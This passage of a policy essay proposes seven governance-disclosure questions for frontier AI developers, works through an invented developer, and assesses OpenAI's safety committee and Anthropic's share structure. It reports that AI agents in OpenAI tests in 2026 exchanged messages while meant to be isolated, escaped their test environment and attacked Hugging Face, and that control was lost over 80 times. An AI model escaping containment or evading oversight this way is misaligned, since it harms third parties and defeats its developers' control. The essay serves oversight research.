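Precise dates make the list harder to evade, because without them a company could call a release a "preview" and leave it out. In an emergency, nobody should wait for a committee meeting to shut a model down, so the decision directors can usefully consider is usually whether to restart it.

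Internal use is the easiest of the five to overlook. The developer survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 16 questions on whistleblowing but only 3 on internal deployments. But according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems.

### The seven questions

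A developer should answer a fixed set of questions rather than choose its own topics. The SEC (2023) argued for set topics in its cybersecurity rule because companies without them may disclose only their strongest points. Some companies replied that detailed requirements would produce boilerplate. That is a danger with questions that begin "describe how", but less of one with questions that require a name or a number.

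| Item | Closest climate line | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseeing body | IFRS S2: name the body. Nothing on members' interests | Which body oversees severe risks from the company's models, who sits on it, and what financial or business ties do its members have to the company, its partners and its rivals? |
| 2. Information | TCFD: how, and how often, the board hears about climate | What reports does the body receive, who writes them, how often, and how soon does it hear about a serious incident? |
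| 3. Decisions considered beforehand | TCFD: whether the board considers climate in plans, budgets and large spending | How many decisions of each of the five kinds did the company make, how many did the body consider first, and with how many days' notice? |
| 4. Expertise and resources | IFRS S2: how the body judges its skills. Nothing on staff or budget | Which members can assess the evidence themselves, and what staff and money does the body control? |
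| 5. Managers | TCFD: responsibilities and reporting lines. IFRS S2: pay | Which managers assess and manage these risks, to whom do they report, and what does their pay depend on? |
| 6. Decision authority | None | For each kind of decision, who decides, who can delay or stop it, and who can overrule or remove those people? |
| 7. Record | None | How often did anyone delay, stop or overrule a decision this year, for how long and why? |

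### Who oversees the risk and what they know

A full answer about the overseeing body names every member and lists their shares in the company and any role at a customer, supplier, investor or rival. It also gives the board's test for independence. A reader can then count how many members would lose money if the company delayed a release. Listed companies already disclose directors' shareholdings, and if directors of a private company object that their finances are private, the company could publish ranges instead of exact amounts.

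Outside directors depend on executives for information, and Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives may tell directors only what they want to hear. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that checks how well the company manages risk and reports to the board rather than to the executives. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. Schuett concedes that executives can find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

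A full answer on information therefore includes who wrote each report, whether anyone outside the executives' chain of command also reports to the committee, and the longest time the committee waited to hear about a serious incident. These details help readers judge whether bad news can reach the directors without passing through someone who would rather hide it.

The SEC considered requiring companies to disclose how often their boards discuss cybersecurity, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures* notes that the final rule left this out. Readers lost little, because a board can discuss a subject every month and spend only five minutes on it each time. A company would find it harder to look good if it disclosed that its board heard about an incident six days after it happened.

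The SEC dropped a requirement to disclose directors' expertise in cybersecurity, as it later did with climate. IR Impact's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* (2023) quotes the SEC's reasoning that directors with broad experience of risk can often oversee specialist managers effectively. An AI developer should still list the committee members' relevant jobs, with dates, and say so if none of them can interpret test results without help, because release decisions can leave little time for outside advice.

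Staff and money are easier to compare than expertise. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* describes a study of almost 3,000 companies in which 40% reported that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 31% could show a dedicated team or resource for governing it. Most of these companies probably use AI rather than develop it, but the gap suggests that some boards have nobody to do the detailed work. A full disclosure counts only the staff who report to the committee, since people on loan from the head of research may be reluctant to criticise their usual boss. A company might hire staff for show once it has to publish the number, but the committee could still put questions to them.

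### Who decides

A full answer gives both the number of decisions the committee considered beforehand and the total number of decisions. "The committee reviewed six releases" could mean six out of six or six out of twenty. The company should count the days of notice from when the committee received the test results, not from when the item appeared on an agenda, so that readers can judge whether the committee had time to ask for another test. The best argument against publishing these figures is that the number of training runs could help competitors guess the company's plans. Publishing the figures after the end of the year would remove most of that advantage.

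The part of the disclosure about managers should mainly cover whether the person who assesses a model's risks works for someone who wants to release it. It should include the share of managers' bonuses that depends on safety and the share that depends on revenue or launch dates. Partnership on AI also suggests covering penalties for breaking the company's commitments on responsible AI.

The developer needs to state who has authority over each of the five decisions, because the person who can stop a release may have no say over internal use. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked "clear decision authority".

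A full answer also covers who can overrule or remove the people with authority over a release. If a committee can veto a release but the full board can dissolve the committee by a simple majority, the veto lasts only as long as most directors accept it. If the founders hold most of the shareholder votes, they can replace the directors too. The answer should also cover what happens when the committee doesn't respond in time. If the release then goes ahead by default, the committee can block it only by acting before the deadline. With these details, a reader can tell whether anyone without a financial interest in a release can stop it.

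Companies might want to stay free to change who decides, especially in a crisis. They could do so and still disclose their decision rights and oversight arrangements, because keeping a page about them up to date should be easy. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect these arrangements to change much less often than models do. They also expect auditing them to cost less and disrupt releases less than auditing models.

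A board's record of using its authority matters most if formal structures have little influence. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that, despite their differences, all of them ultimately resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. A company could refute this only with examples of decisions in which it gave up money for its mission.

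The company also has to define what counts as a delay. According to Not For Private Gain, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified in court that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had held up models on other occasions. A count of formal delays alone would make that committee look less active than it was. A count of zero could mean that the models were safe, that managers withdrew weak proposals early, or that the committee never objects to anything. It would help to report how many proposals managers changed or withdrew after the committee asked questions.

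### Eight topics for OpenAI

In September 2026, staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, used Not For Private Gain to list eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission.

| Requested topic | Matching item |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | 3 and 6 |
| How and when the Safety and Security Committee used its authority | 7 |
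| The committee's money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology | 4 |
| How the committee heard about incidents, and what it did | 2 and 7 |
| How directors who sit on two OpenAI boards handle their divided loyalties | 1 |
| How OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project close to building artificial general intelligence | None |
| Whether the nonprofit would keep control after OpenAI sells shares to the public | 6 |
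| How the board decides which directors are independent | 1 |

Two of the groups' points would improve any developer's disclosure. A committee with a veto over "safety" decisions cannot use it on a decision that the company classes as commercial, so the answer on authority should include the company's definition of "safety". A committee without access to the model has to rely on other people's tests, so the disclosure should cover access along with staff and money. The eight topics don't cover managers' reporting lines or pay, perhaps because the groups were mainly concerned with whether OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company.

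Schuett's work is more about what developers should set up than what they should publish. When Schuett wrote, developers did not appear to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. A developer's answers about the committee, the information it receives and the managers would show whether it has since created them.

### An empty disclosure and a full one

Wexcombe AI is an invented developer of frontier models. Its communications department might write:

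> Our board's safety committee reviews major decisions under our safety framework, and management updates it regularly. Its members have extensive and varied experience, and it has the authority and resources it needs. Our executives are accountable for developing AI responsibly.

This covers six of the seven items, omitting only the record, but the only fact that a reader could check is that the committee exists. A full answer would be more like this:

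> 1. The safety committee oversees severe risks from our models. Ines Calloway (chair) and Marta Osei own no shares in the company and have no ties to its partners or rivals. Tobias Renn owns shares worth $4 million and is a director of a cloud company that sold us $310 million of computing this year.
> 2. The head of safety sends the committee a written report every month. The head of internal audit meets the committee every quarter without other managers present. Our rule is to tell the committee about serious incidents within 24 hours, but once we took six days.
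> 3. We made 20 decisions of the five kinds. The committee considered 13 of them beforehand, including every release. We gave it only two days' notice of one release.
> 4. Marta Osei tested AI models at a government institute for four years. The other two members have no technical background in AI. The committee has two full-time staff and spent $1.9 million of its $3 million budget, mostly on outside tests.
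> 5. The head of safety assesses the risks and the head of research manages them. Both report to the chief executive, but the head of safety can go directly to the committee. Launch dates determine 40% of the head of research's bonus and safety determines 10%. The head of safety's bonus does not depend on launches.
> 6. The table shows who makes each decision and who can stop it. A release waits until the committee responds. The full board can overrule the committee by majority vote. Our two founders hold 58% of shareholders' votes and can remove any director.
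> 7. The committee delayed two releases to wait for further tests. The head of safety delayed one internal use. The committee refused nothing and approved one release against the head of safety's advice. The board did not overrule the committee.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can stop it | Made | Committee considered first | Median notice | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Chief executive | Committee | 3 | 2 | 14 days | None |
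| Internal use | Head of research | Head of safety | 5 | 2 | 3 days | One, of 5 days |
| Release | Chief executive | Committee | 6 | 6 | 6 days | Two, of 9 and 23 days |
| Restart after an incident | Chief executive | Committee | 4 | 1 | 1 day | None |
| Framework change | Full board | Nobody | 2 | 2 | 21 days | None |
| **Total** | | | **20** | **13** | **7 days** | **Three, 37 days in all** |

The committee at Wexcombe has some influence, because it held up one release for more than three weeks. But it concentrates on releases, and considered only two of the five decisions on internal use and one of the four restarts. The company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months before the committee discussed it. The committee can supposedly stop a restart, but to do so it needs to know about the restart beforehand.

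After reading the rest of the answer, an investor or journalist could also ask why one training run began without the committee and what the head of safety objected to. They could ask whether Renn voted on the releases, given that his cloud company gains when Wexcombe needs more computing. Two days is probably too short to commission an outside test, so the committee may have had to accept the company's own results for that release. The committee's powers ultimately depend on the founders, who can replace the whole board.

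Partnership on AI warns that long descriptions of internal structures are unlikely to be material to readers. Wexcombe's full answer is about a page long, but most of it covers what people did.

### Names, secrets and lawsuits

Naming people makes them easier to hold to account, but it can also expose them to harassment, and some good candidates may turn down a job for that reason. A reasonable compromise is to name directors and top executives, who are usually public figures already, and to identify everyone else by job title.

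Publishing vetoes is harder to get right. If investors treat every delay as a sign of trouble, a committee may hesitate to order one, its chair may settle the matter in an unrecorded phone call, or managers may stop bringing doubtful cases to the committee. A committee that wants to look independent could also order a few pointless delays. But without any record, outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that uses its veto from one that never would. It seems best to publish the number and length of delays every year, and to withhold the model's name and the reasons for a fixed period, such as a year, because a single delay in a yearly total is less embarrassing than a headline about a particular model.

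Security justifies withholding some details, but not most of the seven answers. Companies similarly objected that disclosures under the SEC's cybersecurity rule could help attackers plan. The SEC cited one study that found no significant link between how specific a company's disclosures were and later incidents. Another found that companies that described their processes were less likely to later announce a breach than companies that used general language. The SEC cautioned that these results might not apply to its own rule, which requires more detail and makes companies with weak security easier to identify.

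Knowing which monitoring system failed could help a thief far more than knowing that a committee had six days' notice. Instead of publishing details like the name of the system, the company could send them to people who can act on them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with governments and each other, and give key parts of it to independent experts. The public version should still state that the company withheld something and who received it, because readers may otherwise assume there was nothing bad to report.

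An AI developer will have to delay publishing some information. Under the SEC's rule, a listed company normally has four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, but the US attorney general can extend this deadline for reasons of national security. An AI developer could use the same approach and delay publication only if someone outside the company agrees. If the company alone decides when publication is safe, it will be tempted to wait until people have lost interest.

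Lawyers will worry about liability, since a specific statement is easier to prove false. But most of the seven answers describe the past year, so the company can check them before publishing. Reporting that the committee considered all six releases also doesn't commit the company to doing the same next year, unlike a promise in a safety framework. Admissions are a bigger problem, because if the model that Wexcombe released against its head of safety's advice later hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would quote the admission in court. They might have obtained the same fact from company records anyway, but only after deciding to sue. That makes the admission valuable to the public, but few developers are likely to publish one like it unless a regulator requires everyone to.

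### One statement a year or one per model

A yearly statement suits facts that change slowly, such as who sits on the committee and who can overrule it, and puts them all in one place. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that companies scatter information about AI across and within their reports, which makes it hard to analyse. A yearly total also makes it harder for a developer to describe only the decisions that went well.

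Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly statement would typically cover three or more. Readers would learn how the company approved the earliest one only after people had been using it for most of a year. A full statement for every model would fix the delay, but each would repeat the same facts about directors and pay, and readers would soon stop noticing what had changed.

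The two can work together, much as the SEC's rule combines a yearly description of cybersecurity governance with separate reports on incidents. The developer would publish all seven answers once a year and add a short note to each model's release documents. The note would normally name the model, so a company that wanted to keep the reasons for a delay private for a year would have to leave them out. For the release that Wexcombe delayed longest, it could read:

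> The safety committee received the test results on 3 March, seven days before the planned release. It approved the release on 2 April, 23 days after the planned date. The head of safety supported the decision.

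## Filling in the disclosure for OpenAI

Outsiders can piece together part of a disclosure for OpenAI from its announcements, its agreements with two state attorneys general and testimony in a lawsuit, but OpenAI has published nothing as complete as Wexcombe's invented disclosure. An answer is labeled *shown by evidence* if it rests on a signed agreement, sworn testimony or a fact that outsiders can confirm. It is labeled *described only* if OpenAI has stated it but outsiders cannot check it, and *not public* otherwise.

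### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells the models. The Foundation received about 26% of the PBC's shares, but its control comes from a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

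*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under this structure, reports that nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation wanted to replace the PBC's directors for neglecting safety, most of its board would be voting on their own removal.

In 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The board also seems to have known little about the company. According to Lopatto (2026), Helen Toner, a director at the time, later testified that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

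Toner testified in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of "stealing the charity". The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The trial produced the best public evidence on how OpenAI's safety committee works.

### How the committee gained a veto

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) listed nine members, six of whom worked for the company, including Altman and the chief scientist, so the committee was largely reviewing its own members' decisions.

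That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed three other outside directors as members: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. It gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release. The update did not make clear whether the committee could delay a release on its own.

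The agreements of October 2025 are clearer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have opposed the reorganisation. In return for not objecting, they obtained the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of these concern board oversight:

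- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC stays with the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does about safety and security.
- The SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
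- The SSC's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all the PBC board's meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- The PBC must supply the staff, technology and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge.
- Within a year, at least one director besides the chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

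The first commitment is unusual because directors of other PBCs must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, while OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests on safety questions.

In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter described the agreements as largely confirming powers that the committee already had. They do make those powers harder to take away, because the nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, and a dispute over the agreement can go to court.

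The table sorts what outsiders can learn about each of the seven items.

| Item | Shown by evidence | Described only | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseeing body | The SSC's members and some of their business ties | The independence of most PBC directors | The board's test for independence, and members' full interests |
| 2. Information | The chair's right to attend PBC board meetings | Briefings on major releases and "regular" reports | Who writes the reports, how often, and when the SSC learned of incidents |
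| 3. Decisions considered beforehand | Reviews of some releases | Briefings on all major releases | The number of decisions of each kind, and the days of notice |
| 4. Expertise and resources | Members' careers, the PBC's duty to supply resources, and about 200 safety staff who work for the company | Regular contact with the company's safety teams | The SSC's own staff and budget |
| 5. Managers | The head of safety's departure in July 2026 | The role of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Current reporting lines, and how pay depends on safety |
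| 6. Decision authority | The power to halt a release | Authority over other safety decisions | The two documents that define this authority |
| 7. Record | Two formal requests for a delay, and other delays after questions | None | Which models, when, for how long and why |

### Members and their outside interests

The SSC had four members in November 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, so it has five unless someone has left. Three of the five (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the PBC's board. They may have to weigh shareholders' interests when considering a planned share sale and, on the same day, disregard those interests when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

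D'Angelo has business ties as well. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the attorneys general's agreements. Wexcombe's format would list both ties next to his name, though neither shows that his judgement on safety has suffered.

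Not For Private Gain counted six of the wider board's ten directors in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The California agreement requires most PBC directors to be independent, but the PBC's board itself decides whether a tie could compromise a director's judgement. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so every other director would count as independent if employment were the only test.

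Even a member with no personal investments works for a nonprofit that holds shares in the PBC. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The money would go to charity, which makes the incentive easier to defend but doesn't remove it.

Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, gave the nonprofit a second director who is not on the PBC's board. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. OpenAI added a new person instead, so nine people still sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" but accepts that it met the requirement.

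### When the committee heard about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. The SSC would also receive regular reports on current and future models and meet the safety teams. These arrangements sound sensible, and an incident in 2026 is the best available test of whether bad news reaches the committee in time under them.

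In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Not For Private Gain assembled these dates from OpenAI's own reports and from news coverage:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should be isolated from each other begin exchanging messages. Staff notice that month but do not see why it matters |
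| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the tests, but advise that there is no need to stop them |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI also announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation, so the committee presumably knew by 21 July. That was ten weeks after the agents began exchanging messages and two weeks after the tests resumed. The committee may have heard much earlier, but as of September nothing public showed whether it had.

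The answer matters most for the restart on 7 July. If the SSC already knew about the problem, it either accepted the restart or failed to prevent it. If it did not know, managers made the kind of decision that directors can usefully consider, without involving them. In fairness, the managers had not understood what the agents were doing, and a crashed server doesn't look like a matter for the board. This shows the weakness of leaving staff to judge what directors need to hear. A rule requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment to the committee would not depend on anyone recognising a serious one.

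On 16 November, California sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and has since refused to give investigators detailed information about its incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. A full disclosure would also include how many of the incidents reached the SSC, and how quickly.

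OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company has published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI has published a good deal about what its agents did but very little about what its directors knew. The lawsuit may reveal more, since the Foundation is a defendant and the SSC is one of its committees.

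### Which decisions reach the committee

The public record on the five kinds of decision is very uneven.

| Decision | What is public about the SSC's part |
|---|---|
| Large training run | Nothing, even about a pause in August 2026 |
| Internal use | Nothing |
| Release | OpenAI states that leaders brief the committee on major releases, and the committee can halt them |
| Restart after an incident | Nothing, including the restart on 7 July |
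| Framework change | OpenAI stated in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, but not whether it approved the 2026 one |

OpenAI has named few examples even for releases. It has said that the SSC reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, a 2024 model, before launch. Outsiders do not know how many releases went ahead without such a review, or how long the committee had to study the results.

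The August pause is the most interesting gap. OpenAI found that its then-unreleased model Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability, and it stopped many training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. Altman presented it as the company keeping its word. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

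This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, but the board's role is still unclear. The SSC may have demanded the pause, approved it or learned of it afterwards.

### Expertise without staff

The SSC has more relevant expertise than Wexcombe's fictional committee. Kolter and Christiano can both read test results without help, Nakasone used to run US Cyber Command, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel.

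Christiano is also unusually worried about losing control of AI. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) estimates a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year, and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He says that his joining neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's practices, and he wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is difficult to judge a committee this way when its proceedings are confidential.

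All of the SSC's members are part-time directors, so they need staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the PBC. The nonprofit hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

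The committee may well have no staff of its own. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Kolter's testimony that about 200 people at the company work on safety. OpenAI could reply that the committee can ask them, but they work for the managers whom the committee oversees.

If the committee has no staff, that is probably because the nonprofit's directors have not asked for any, rather than because the PBC refused to pay. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit's board has the final say when the two sides disagree about what resources it reasonably needs.

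### The managers and the two frameworks

In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety work back into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The company also split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts this as the third safety team the company has broken up. OpenAI might argue that safety researchers do better work alongside the people who build the models. Kolter made a similar point in court about two teams OpenAI had dissolved earlier, testifying that other teams now do some of their research.

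The change still makes it more important for OpenAI to publish its reporting lines. If the people who assess a model's risks now report to the head of research, their boss has a reason to want the model finished. OpenAI does not appear to have published who these assessors report to, or how much executives' pay depends on safety.

OpenAI's safety frameworks don't settle who decides either. The older Preparedness Framework describes the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging risks and safeguards, but the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 doesn't. Not For Private Gain points to two other differences. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models that outsiders can use. The newer one also lacks the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability.

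But the older framework is out of date. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the reorganisation, so it does not reflect the division between the nonprofit and the PBC or the SSC's agreed power to require safeguards and halt releases. In August 2026 the company promised to update it. Until it does, finding out who decides on a release requires combining two frameworks and two legal agreements that do not fit together well.

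The SSC's authority over releases is fairly clear, but its authority over training, testing and restarts is less so. The California agreement gives the SSC the right to approve safety and security actions "with respect to model development and deployment", which should cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The details are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and in the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and neither is public. California's attorney general was due to receive the contract. OpenAI could answer much of the sixth question by publishing both documents, with redactions if necessary.

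The resolution might also show who can overrule the committee. The nonprofit's full board presumably can, since it granted the committee its powers. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company that wants to release the models.

### Two requests for a delay

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted or required changes to a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He partly answered the question under oath in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback from the company.

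Kolter's testimony is the strongest evidence in the disclosure, because few developers' directors have had to answer such a question in court. The case was against OpenAI, so he had some reason to make its oversight look effective, but a false answer would have been risky because company records could contradict it.

The testimony still leaves out most of what Wexcombe disclosed. Kolter's quoted answer does not identify the two models, the dates, the length of the delays or the reasons. The delays may have come before or after the agreements with the attorneys general. The answer also omits the total number of releases, so readers cannot tell how demanding the committee is. "Requested" is weaker than "required". The lack of pushback could mean the company respects the committee's authority, or the committee asked only for short delays that caused little disruption.

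The record also concerns releases, while the worst known failure happened during testing. OpenAI later said that its agents began exchanging messages on the day Kolter testified. A committee could review every release carefully and still miss such an incident.

### The missing mission report

OpenAI's annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to fill these gaps. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC had not published one by early September 2026, and none appears to have been published by early December, more than a year after the reorganisation. The California agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI may not consider the report late.

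The report may disappoint, because the agreement requires it to demonstrate progress toward the mission but doesn't specify its contents. OpenAI could fill it with grants and medical research and never mention the SSC, which is why the two advocacy groups sent their list of eight topics in advance. In the meantime, OpenAI has allowed some outside scrutiny. On the day California sued, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

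In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked California to revisit the whole deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). California's attorney general already has a simpler option. The agreement requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit board's committees twice a year. Officials could use any of these meetings to ask when the SSC learned of the escaped agents, and then press OpenAI to publish the answer.

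## Filling in the disclosure for Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed in detail who elects its directors but has said very little about who can stop a model. Most of the detail comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, which contains the prospectus for its initial public offering. That version left the price blank. On 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion in all. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the offering as the largest ever. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day trading began, gives an account of Anthropic's voting arrangements that matches the October filing, so later amendments do not seem to have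 changed who controls the company.

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Holder | What it lets the holder do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Cast one vote per share | Never more than 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Share in the company's profits | No vote, except where the law requires one |
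| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of three directors | No share in profits |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | No vote on general matters and no share in profits |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Vote on a few specified matters | No share in profits |

Class F consists of a single share. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the founders use the Class F share. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share lapses after the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Dina (2026),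 in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that the seven do not include Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder.

The filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect any vote. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

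Nasdaq usually expects independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the LTBT, even though the trust was meant to make the board more independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

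### How the founders could outvote the trust

The LTBT has four directors to the founders' three, so its apparent control of the board depends on a single seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one of the trust's four directors as "designated". If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees.

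Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, and the board votes on it. The trust can replace three of its directors with people who will vote against the release. If the designated director sides with the founders' three, the board still approves the release by four votes to three. The trust could try to remove that director, but the committee on which Daniela Amodei sits could object, and then the employees would decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

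Nobody knows which side the employees would take. A profitable release would make employees who own shares richer, and OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in 2023. But many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and employees would know more about the model than the trustees.

In late October the trust lacked even its bare majority because one of its four seats was empty. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, then resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written before the prospectus came out, notes that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided a vote that split the trust's three directors from the other three. The prospectus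 describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which is accurate even when the fourth seat is empty.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large. As loops points out, the charter contained no such mechanism, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public. If the mechanism survived the listing and counts votes in the usual way, the founders would supply more than half of the votes needed, and nobody could use it without them.

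### What the prospectus added

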